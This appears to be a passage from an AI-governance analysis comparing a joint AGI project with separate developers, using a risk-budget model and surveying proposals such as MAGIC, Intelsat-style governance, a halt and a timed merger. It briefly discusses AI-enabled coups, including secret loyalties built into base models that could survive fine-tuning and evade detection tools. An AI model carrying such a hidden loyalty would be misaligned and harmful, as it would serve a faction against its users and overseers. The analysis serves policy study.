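This calculation sets aside outside states for now and assumes that everyone who builds advanced AI keeps to one budget. The drawbacks of separate developers are then duplicated work and racing, while those of a joint project are lost variety, weaker outside checks and the danger of a power seizure. Each model described so far covers only some of these effects. The one below combines them in about the simplest way possible, using four numbers. It is only an illustration, and some of the numbers are guesses.

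### The model and its break-even point

The benchmark is a hypothetical single careful developer that has no rivals to hurry it but gets the full benefit of outside criticism and competing ideas. One unit of capability is the amount this developer could gain for one unit of cumulative hazard. Real developers gain less capability per unit of hazard.

| Symbol | Meaning in this model | Starting value |
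|---|---|---|
| B | The budget, in cumulative hazard | 0.105, which is a 10% risk |
| D | Duplication factor for three developers | 2 |
| m | How many times racing multiplies the hazard of an advance | 2 |
| g | How many times a joint project's lost variety and weaker checks multiply it | 1.5 |
| q | Power-seizure hazard that a joint project adds, compared with separate developers | Unknown |

Separate developers pay m × D units of hazard for each unit of capability, because racing makes an advance more dangerous and several of them make it. With a budget of B, they reach a capability of B/(mD). A joint project has to set aside q before it trains anything. It pays g units of hazard per unit of capability out of what is left, so it reaches (B − q)/g. It gets further than the separate developers when

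(B − q)/g > B/(mD).

Multiplying both sides by g and solving for q gives

q < B(1 − g/(mD)).

The right-hand side is the break-even value, the most power-seizure hazard a joint project can add before it does worse than separate developers. If g is larger than mD, the break-even value is negative, and the joint project does worse even if nobody would use it to seize power.

### Three cases with a 10% budget

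All three cases assume three developers and a g of 1.5.

| Situation | m | D | Joint project's capability relative to separate developers', if q = 0 | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race, half of the risk is common | 2 | 2 | 2.7 times | 0.066 |
| A common rule ends the race, half of the risk is common | 1 | 2 | 1.3 times | 0.026 |
| A common rule ends the race, 90% of the risk is common | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 times | None |

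The joint project can add a 6.4% chance of a power seizure and still do as well as racing developers. If a common rule ends the race, it can add only 2.6%. If the developers also share most of their risk, separate work duplicates so little that the joint project's own drawbacks outweigh the benefit of avoiding duplication.

While the race lasts, the joint project gets more from the same total at q = 0, whatever share of the risk is common, because mD can't fall below 2. Once a rule ends the race, the joint project gets more only if less than 75% of the risk is common.

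The model assumes that someone enforces the budget, and strict enforcement should itself push m towards 1, because developers would pace themselves to make their shares last. If a regulator can hold everyone to a total, the common-rule cases are probably the fairer comparison, and they favour a merger much less.

### What stands behind the numbers

Of the factors in this calculation, racing has the most support, though that support is theoretical. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs incur 2.2 times as much hazard as the same three labs under a common rule that delays them by at most a year. Both cases have three labs, so the ratio doesn't count duplication a second time. The AI Futures Project's drop from 75% to 40% implies a hazard ratio of 2.7, but this only weakly confirms Gan's result because Gan used the 40% figure to set how productive safety research is.

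The ratio also depends on how much arriving early helps a lab win the market. If a head start counts for half as much as Gan assumes, the racing labs put only 8% of their computing power into capability research and run a 49% risk, hardly more than the 47% under the one-year rule. The ratio is then about 1.1, but it rises to 2.7 if a head start counts for twice as much as Gan assumes. Doubling the time that full-speed development takes, from 18 months to 36, changes the ratio only to 2.5. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* supports a ratio above 1 on separate grounds, but it finds that consolidation helps only in some environments, so any one figure may not hold everywhere.

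For D, nobody knows how much of the risk is common, so with three developers it is probably somewhere between 1 and 3.

The value of g is a guess, but the earlier example gives a rough check. In it, one developer has a 30% chance of finding a hidden flaw and three have a 66% chance. With other risks held at 2%, losing two of the three searches multiplies total hazard by 1.7 if the flaw adds a 10% risk, and by 1.9 if it adds 20%. These figures assume that developers miss things independently. Programmers and AI models tend to make the same mistakes, and if AI companies do too, g is closer to 1. Bureaucracy, or teams racing one another inside the project, would raise g again.

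Existing estimates cover power-seizure risk as a whole, but q is only the part that a joint project adds. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and calls the number "very made up". His reasoning supposes about a 40% chance for each of two necessary steps: that a company leader decides to do something as extreme as building in a secret loyalty, and that it works. That would give 16%, and Davidson says that including the route through the president might raise the figure.

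A 10% risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.105, the same as the whole budget here. A joint project that raised that hazard by 63% would break even with racing developers, and one that raised it by 25% would break even with developers under a common rule. With nonplus's 23% risk of extreme power concentration, the break-even increases are about 25% and 10%. Nobody has shown that a merger would have an effect of that size, but nothing in the literature rules it out.

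The sign of q could even depend on what the joint project is compared with. Davidson thinks today's safeguards are so poor that a very carefully designed central project might make a coup less likely than it is now, though several well-regulated projects would probably lower the risk further. So q might be negative compared with today's companies, but it is probably positive compared with companies under a strict common rule, at least if the same regulation makes them more transparent. The joint project would then have its highest q in the cases where it can least tolerate a high one.

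### What moves the answer most

Doubling m or D has the same effect on the break-even value as halving g, so how much each of the three matters depends on how wide its plausible range is. The table starts from the racing case and changes one number at a time.

| Input changed | Break-even q at the low end | Break-even q at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| m, from 1 to 2.7 | 0.026 | 0.076 |
| D, from 1 to 3 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
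| g, from 1 to 3 | 0.079 | 0.026 |

The break-even value stays between 0.026 and 0.079 throughout, but q could be anywhere from below zero to more than the entire budget. Power-seizure risk therefore affects the answer most, and it has the least evidence behind it. Among the technical factors, m deserves the most attention because governments can change it by ending a race by law. They have little control over how many of their companies' mistakes are shared.

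The size of the budget also matters, because q is a fixed deduction from it in the model. For example, a joint project that adds a 5% chance of a power seizure adds a cumulative hazard of 0.051.

| Total budget | Break-even q if developers race | Break-even q under a common rule | Which structure gets further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.003 | Separate developers |
| 10% | 0.066 | 0.026 | Joint project only if developers would otherwise race |
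| 40% | 0.319 | 0.128 | Joint project |

This result makes it harder to argue for both a very strict limit and a single project. The political danger of a merger could fit within a 40% risk limit, but probably not within a 1% limit.

The power-seizure hazard may not be fixed, however. If the project stopped while its models were still too weak to run an army or a government, its leaders would have less to seize power with. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to capability, by p for each unit, the joint project reaches a capability of B/(g + p). This is more than many developers would reach if g + p is less than mD, whatever the size of the budget. Under a common rule with half of the risk in common, p would have to be below 0.5, or a third of the project's technical hazard per unit.

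### If competition and wide access matter

So far, the structures have been compared only by the capability each reaches. But people benefit from AI only when they can use it, and Forethought expects competing developers to give more people access. In the AXRP interview, Davidson extends this to other countries, arguing that American companies competing for foreign customers lower prices for the rest of the world, while a dictator who controlled all the companies could make them charge extortionate prices.

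Let w be the number of times more valuable a unit of capability is when separate developers supply it. The joint project now provides more benefit if

q < B(1 − wg/(mD)).

With w at 1.5, the break-even value of q in the racing case falls from 0.066 to 0.046, and under a common rule the joint project loses even at q = 0. At q = 0, it loses to developers under a common rule if w is above 1.33, and to racing developers if w is above 2.67.

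Both thresholds assume that twice the capability brings twice the benefit. If benefits grew only with the square root of capability, the joint project's technical lead would be worth less, and a w of 1.15 or 1.63 would cancel it.

Nobody has measured w. It would be close to 1 if the joint project licensed its models to many companies that competed to adapt and sell them. But separate developers who stop racing have more computing power left for customers. Gan's labs use 45% of their computing power to serve customers while they race and 87% under the one-year rule. The model in the table of cases does not count this benefit of a common rule.

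### If power-seizure risk has its own limit

With a separate limit, q no longer counts against the technical budget. The joint project then reaches more capability than separate developers whenever g is less than mD, as in the first two rows of the table of cases, provided its power-seizure risk stays within the ceiling. For example, if the ceiling is 0.02 and a joint project under a common rule adds exactly that much, it would reach 33% more capability than separate developers, compared with 8% more if the 0.02 counted against a single total.

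A riskier project that added 0.04 of power-seizure risk would beat racing developers by 65% under a single total, but it would exceed the ceiling of 0.02. If power-seizure risk counts toward the total and also has a ceiling, q has to be below both the ceiling and the break-even value. In the racing case, the ceiling is the lower of the two.

### What the model leaves out

The factors depend on each other more than the formula assumes. Developers who have 90% of their risk in common are probably alike in other ways, in which case merging them loses little variety. If that lowered g to 1.1, the joint project could match or beat separate developers in the third case, but only if it added no more than 0.009 of power-seizure hazard. Racing and duplication are also connected, because a close race leaves followers less time to learn from the leader's mistakes. Ending the race could therefore lower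 D as well as m, and help separate developers more than the second case suggests.

Capability doesn't rise in proportion to the hazard spent, either. Gan puts three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of the capability range. If careful development had the same pattern and a total hazard of 0.63, a 10% budget in the racing case would take separate developers 13% of the way from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at everything. It would take a joint project with no power-seizure risk 29% of the way. The joint project still gets further, since both structures face the same curve, but its lead shrinks from 2.7 times to 2.2 times.

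All of the results above also assume that the limit is enforced. If it failed and racing developers continued until they matched the joint project, their cumulative hazard would be 0.28, which is a risk of nearly 25% instead of 10%. Weak enforcement therefore strengthens the case for a merger, unless the joint project is just as hard to stop.

Any hazard that both structures face equally must be subtracted from the budget first. These hazards include the risk from a state that stays outside and the power-seizure risk that would exist with or without a merger. Davidson's 10% for power seizure would by itself leave nothing for development. If the shared hazards came to 0.05, the break-even value would fall to 0.035 against racing developers and 0.014 under a common rule.

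A merger might also change what outsiders do. Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up, and the extra hazard would count against the joint project in the same way as q. Under a common rule, an extra hazard of 0.03 would make the merger a loss, even if its leaders could be trusted completely.

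## Arrangements between one project and many developers

Governments have options between one organisation that does everything and several rivals that each do everything. One body could hold the risk budget while others do the work, or one could do the dangerous work while others sell the results. The arrangement could also change as AI becomes more capable.

| Design | Who holds the budget | Who may advance the frontier | Who may use the results | Main problem left |
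|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint project | The project | The project | Members, and anyone they agree to serve | Concentrated power |
| One project trains base models, companies adapt them | The project | The project | Competing companies and their customers | Adapting a model may itself advance the frontier |
| Separate developers under common limits | A regulator | Every licensed developer | Each developer's customers | Duplicated risk |
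| Developers publish every finding | A regulator, if anyone | All of them, from a shared frontier | Anyone, including foreign rivals | Spread of dangerous knowledge |
| Halt, then a joint project | The states in the agreement, then the project | Nobody, then the project | Users of existing models, then whoever the project serves | The halt may never end, or may fail |
| Separate developers that merge later | A regulator, then the project | Every licensed developer, then the project | Each developer's customers, then whoever the project serves | Choosing the moment to merge |

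### The full joint project

An early and very strict version comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI using more than a set amount of computing power, with a suggested limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs by anyone else, while narrow systems for tasks like medical imaging or fraud detection could continue.

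MAGIC would start by building models that matched existing ones but were provably safe. Only then would it slowly make them more capable, stopping whenever it couldn't show that they were safe. All members would share its discoveries. Starting with safe models suits a risk budget because the project would add little risk until it had better methods. But this plan depends on finding safer designs, and Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that there was little empirical evidence for them.

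Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed a middle tier in which companies could train models of intermediate size if they first gave evidence that the risk was acceptably low. Governments would also build a "kill switch" for halting training and withdrawing models, and rehearse using it.

Hausenloy and colleagues themselves raised the main technical objection, that a single centralised facility could be inefficient and limit innovation. They offered a variant with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, but said it would make security and control harder. They did not address whether states would agree to the ban.

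MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026, focuses much more on what the United States might accept. The project it proposes would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop its models.

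Countries would have votes in proportion to their ownership, and companies would have none. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

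The second condition matters because the United States could hold more than two thirds of the votes. If companies bought the entire 23%, and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' agreement, so under it the United States could end up making every decision alone.

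The treaty's list of major decisions includes which company to hire, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not when to start a training run, which is when the project would incur step hazard. A general safety policy for development would need two thirds of the votes, so a risk budget would need to be part of that policy. Otherwise the United States could decide alone how quickly to use up the budget.

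The design also has physical safeguards against a member that tries to take over the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights so that unlocking them required six founders. One method is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key as one point on a random curve and gives each founder a different point. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six points determine it and therefore the key, while five reveal nothing about the key.

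Splitting the key protects a stored model better than a running one, because today's chips need decrypted weights to run a model. The kill switches would address this weakness, but MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept them. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

Non-member countries would be in good standing if they didn't launch cyberattacks on members and didn't train any model above 10^27 FLOP without permission. In return, they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the conditions would lose all AI-related trade. These terms would give non-members a reason to stay within the budget, though China might still prefer its own project.

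The strongest objection is that the United States would largely control the project. MacAskill replies that it would probably reject an arrangement that gave it less control, and that the likely alternative is American control without partners. Another difficulty for a risk budget is that the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get well ahead of competitors. MacAskill would accept earlier AGI in exchange for the ability to stop and start development, but that is worthwhile only if the project does stop. He has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

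### What Intelsat did

The model for this design is Intelsat, a satellite organisation. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own a global communications network. An American company managed Intelsat and paid other companies to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

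The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of them, such as budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so their support was then enough, and the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

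Intelsat's members agreed quickly because they promised to renegotiate later, and in 1973 they capped the American vote at 40%. MacAskill's proposal likewise postpones the final agreement, which would be due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Renegotiation would be harder with AGI because a country that effectively controlled it might no longer need its allies' consent, whereas the United States still needed its allies despite its lead in satellites.

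Intelsat also kept its near-monopoly for only a little over a decade. Domestic satellite systems competed with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and it became a private company in 2001. Armed forces had their own satellites. None of these other systems made Intelsat's satellites more dangerous, but a separate military AI project would open another frontier of AI development and use part of the risk budget.

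### One project trains the models, many companies sell them

A design that divides the work came out of the debate about Forethought's paper on a single Western project. A single project would do all the pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. The project would also check the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then fine-tune the models (train them further for particular uses), build products and sell them.

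The project could not sell anything itself, so it couldn't charge monopoly prices or use profits to influence politicians. The companies would compete to make the technology useful, and no Western rival would be racing the project to train the next model.

Competitive sales might remove the disadvantage in access that a joint project had in the earlier calculation. If the companies' own checks also lowered the penalty for lost variety from 1.5 to 1.25, the project could add 0.039 of power-seizure hazard, instead of 0.026, before doing worse than developers under a common rule.

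The hardest part is keeping the project as weak as its charter requires. It would still make AI agents for its own research, so its leaders would have the strongest AI before anyone else. If they put a secret loyalty into a base model, it might survive fine-tuning and reach every company's products, including any tools for detecting it.

The boundary between pre-training and later work is also uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) warns that new methods could get much more out of fine-tuning, or out of the computation a model does while answering. A company might then advance the frontier without pre-training. The project could prevent this by keeping the weights on its own servers and limiting how much fine-tuning each company does. That would also leave fewer places to steal the weights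 from, but it would return to the project much of the control the design was supposed to remove.

### Separate developers under common limits

A regulator could instead hold the budget and give each developer a share. The critic who compared AI development to drawing balls from an urn considered this centralisation too, if the regulator decided who could train which models, when and how. The reply was that the paper used "centralised" only for a world with one project doing pre-training. The distinction matters for the risk of a power seizure, because being able to stop a company's training run doesn't give a regulator an AI that could hack an army.

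Rules of this kind can end a race, but they leave developers duplicating one another's risks and do little about rivalry between countries. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes reducing that rivalry through shared ownership. People, companies and governments worldwide would buy shares in the firms developing AGI. The host country would set safety rules and could halt development, but would promise not to nationalise the firms or force foreigners to sell their shares.

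The model works with one firm or several, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. In the single-firm version, the government might subsidise the leading firm, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust enforcement so that the leading firm could buy those competitors. That would avoid duplication but concentrate power. With several firms, the government would do none of this, and the industry would look much as it does today.

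Many people can own shares while a few hold most of the votes. In a hypothetical example from Bostrom, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and special shares, which could go to founders, carry 1,000 each. If the founders' special shares made up just 1% of all shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely distributed too.

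He also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans, and by nobody else, would score 0.96.

Foreign investors might be less eager to race against a firm they partly owned, much as teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take more care when there is less enmity between them. But a state might fear that the United States would refuse to sell it the most powerful systems, and owning shares would not protect it from that. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own programmes, but argues that a purely American government project or a company closed to foreign investors would give them even more reason to do so.

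Another objection is that AI may change faster than governments can write rules. Bostrom suggests placing officials inside the firm or setting up a board to watch it continuously. This would help a regulator enforce a monthly risk limit, but it could also bring a president and a leading AI company closer together, and nonplus considers that combination one of the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

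### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that separate labs would stop racing if they all published their capability research immediately. Publication would remove the model's two incentives to race, which are the prize for speed and the danger that each lab ignores.

With full publication, every lab would work from the same frontier, which would advance according to their average research effort. If one of three labs did more research, all three would arrive earlier by the same amount, so its chance of winning would stay at one third. Its extra work would have a third of the effect on both the arrival date and the hazard that it would have if all three labs did the same. The lab would therefore face the same trade-off between time and danger as the whole industry, and would choose the same pace as under a common rule, with the same 6% risk of catastrophe.

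Publication would be imperfect in practice. In the model, publishing three months late would multiply a lab's odds against each rival by 1.25, raising its chance of the prize from 33% to 39%. Research that labs kept private would also restore part of the reason to race, and published findings would reach foreign rivals.

The model also includes no reason for a lab to publish. Each lab would gain by reading its rivals' work while hiding its own, so someone would have to enforce publication. Terrorists and criminals could also misuse published research. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted nearly the opposite policy. MAGIC would vet its work even before showing it to scientists from member countries, because a method for getting more out of small models could make the largest ones far more powerful.

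A compromise would be to share findings only among licensed labs with good security. The more they shared, the more they would resemble branches of a joint project, though each could keep its own managers and safety methods.

### Joint safety work and antitrust law

Developers could also cooperate on safety while keeping their capability research secret. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the options: testing one another's models, reporting incidents, exchanging alignment methods, pooling computing power for safety work, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an arrangement for sharing safety information but has published few details of how it works.

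Reporting incidents would help followers avoid the leader's mistakes, which would lower the duplication factor. Better safety methods would reduce everyone's hazard, though Gan finds that racing labs would respond by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would increase the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

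American antitrust law may discourage even useful cooperation. It restricts agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or reduce output, and an agreement to pause development could look like an agreement to reduce output. Sharing commercially sensitive information can also create legal risk. Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action can deter companies, whether or not a case would succeed. Until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. Felstead suggests new guidance and legal protection for certain kinds of safety work, modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research.

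In late 2026, antitrust law is clearer on agreements to set safety standards than on agreements to limit speed. Gan points to 2025 Justice Department guidance that places qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting under the "rule of reason", where a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly and set safety standards, and Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns. The Accord doesn't cover speed, so it doesn't support an agreement to slow down.

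The best argument against loosening antitrust law is that companies could use safety as a pretext for forming a cartel. Gan replies that the law can distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that an exemption would be harmless. A limit on pace set by Congress would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement.

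### A halt that ends in a joint project

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose stopping frontier development before anyone forms a joint project. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitored those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

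The coalition would also ban research towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the limit could reach capabilities that take 243 times as much computing power today.

The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a long record of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project.

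Gan's formula for a pause gives a rough idea of what a halt might achieve. If development stops for L months and then continues at full speed, the cumulative hazard is

H = (h/σ)(1 − e^(−σL)) + 1.386 × e^(−σL).

Here h is the initial state hazard, 0.00235 a month, and σ is the rate at which safety knowledge grows, 0.086 a month. With a five-year halt, the cumulative hazard is 0.027 from waiting and 0.008 from the development that follows. The total of 0.035 corresponds to a risk of 3.4%, compared with 75% without a halt. This assumes that safety research would stay equally productive for five years without stronger models to study, and nobody knows whether it would.

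If a halt worked this well, it would weaken the technical case for the joint project at the end. Suppose one developer's hazard is 0.008 and the duplication factor is 2. Separate developers would then have a combined hazard of 0.016, which a merger could reduce by only 0.008. A 1% chance that someone used the joint project to seize power would outweigh that reduction. Separate developers would still need a common rule to keep them from racing.

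Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers making the creation of a global project a condition for relaxing a halt. Inspectors could easily verify that the project existed, but that would not show that development had become safe. Finke's main objection is that the condition might never be met. A global project would need cooperation that may be unprecedented, and it could become powerful compared with any one member state, so few governments might want it. If the agreement required a particular country to join, that country could prolong the halt by refusing.

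Finke therefore prefers a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the signatories couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider catching up. The deadline would make it harder for one country to prolong the halt indefinitely, but it would also let companies prepare to resume at full speed.

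Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt they propose could fail if a country trained superintelligence in secret or openly broke the agreement, especially since the chips would still exist. They answer that strong monitoring and enforcement should be enough, and that destroying the chips would make an agreement harder to reach. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

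### Merging at a set capability

Developers could instead remain separate while AI is relatively weak and merge before it becomes very dangerous. They would try different methods early, when mistakes do less harm, and would not each repeat the riskiest advances later.

Suppose one careful developer would incur a cumulative hazard of 0.10 between automated coding and AI that beats top experts at everything, with three quarters of that hazard in the second half of the capability range, as in Gan's scenario. Suppose also that a common rule prevents racing. The table uses a duplication factor of 2 for separate developers and a penalty of 1.5 for a joint project, and it leaves out power-seizure risk.

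| Arrangement | Hazard in the first half | Hazard in the second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate throughout | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Joint throughout | 0.038 | 0.113 | 0.150 |
| Separate, then merged halfway | 0.050 | 0.113 | 0.163 |

Merging halfway brings three quarters of the benefit of merging at the start. Merging a quarter of the way through would bring roughly nine tenths, because so little of the hazard comes early. Merging later would also shorten the joint project's monopoly, although the monopoly would still cover the months when its AI was most useful for seizing power.

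OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, contains a voluntary promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified. The critic in the debate over Forethought's paper also doubted that companies would willingly share valuable secrets with competitors, even secrets that would make AI safer.

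A government could make the merger compulsory, but it would have to know when to act. Scher and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous capabilities, so a trigger that depends on clear evidence might come too late. At full speed in Gan's scenario, the second half of the capability range takes about three months, whereas Intelsat's founders took about two years to get from an American law to an international agreement. Governments would therefore need to settle the terms in advance, set the trigger early and stop frontier training while the companies merged.

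The trigger could also create a race. If the leading company expected to run the joint project, every company would want to be ahead on the day of the merger. Governments could reduce that incentive by fixing ownership shares beforehand and choosing the director independently. The leader might still try to delay the merger by hiding how capable its models were, so outside assessors would have to decide when the companies had reached the trigger.
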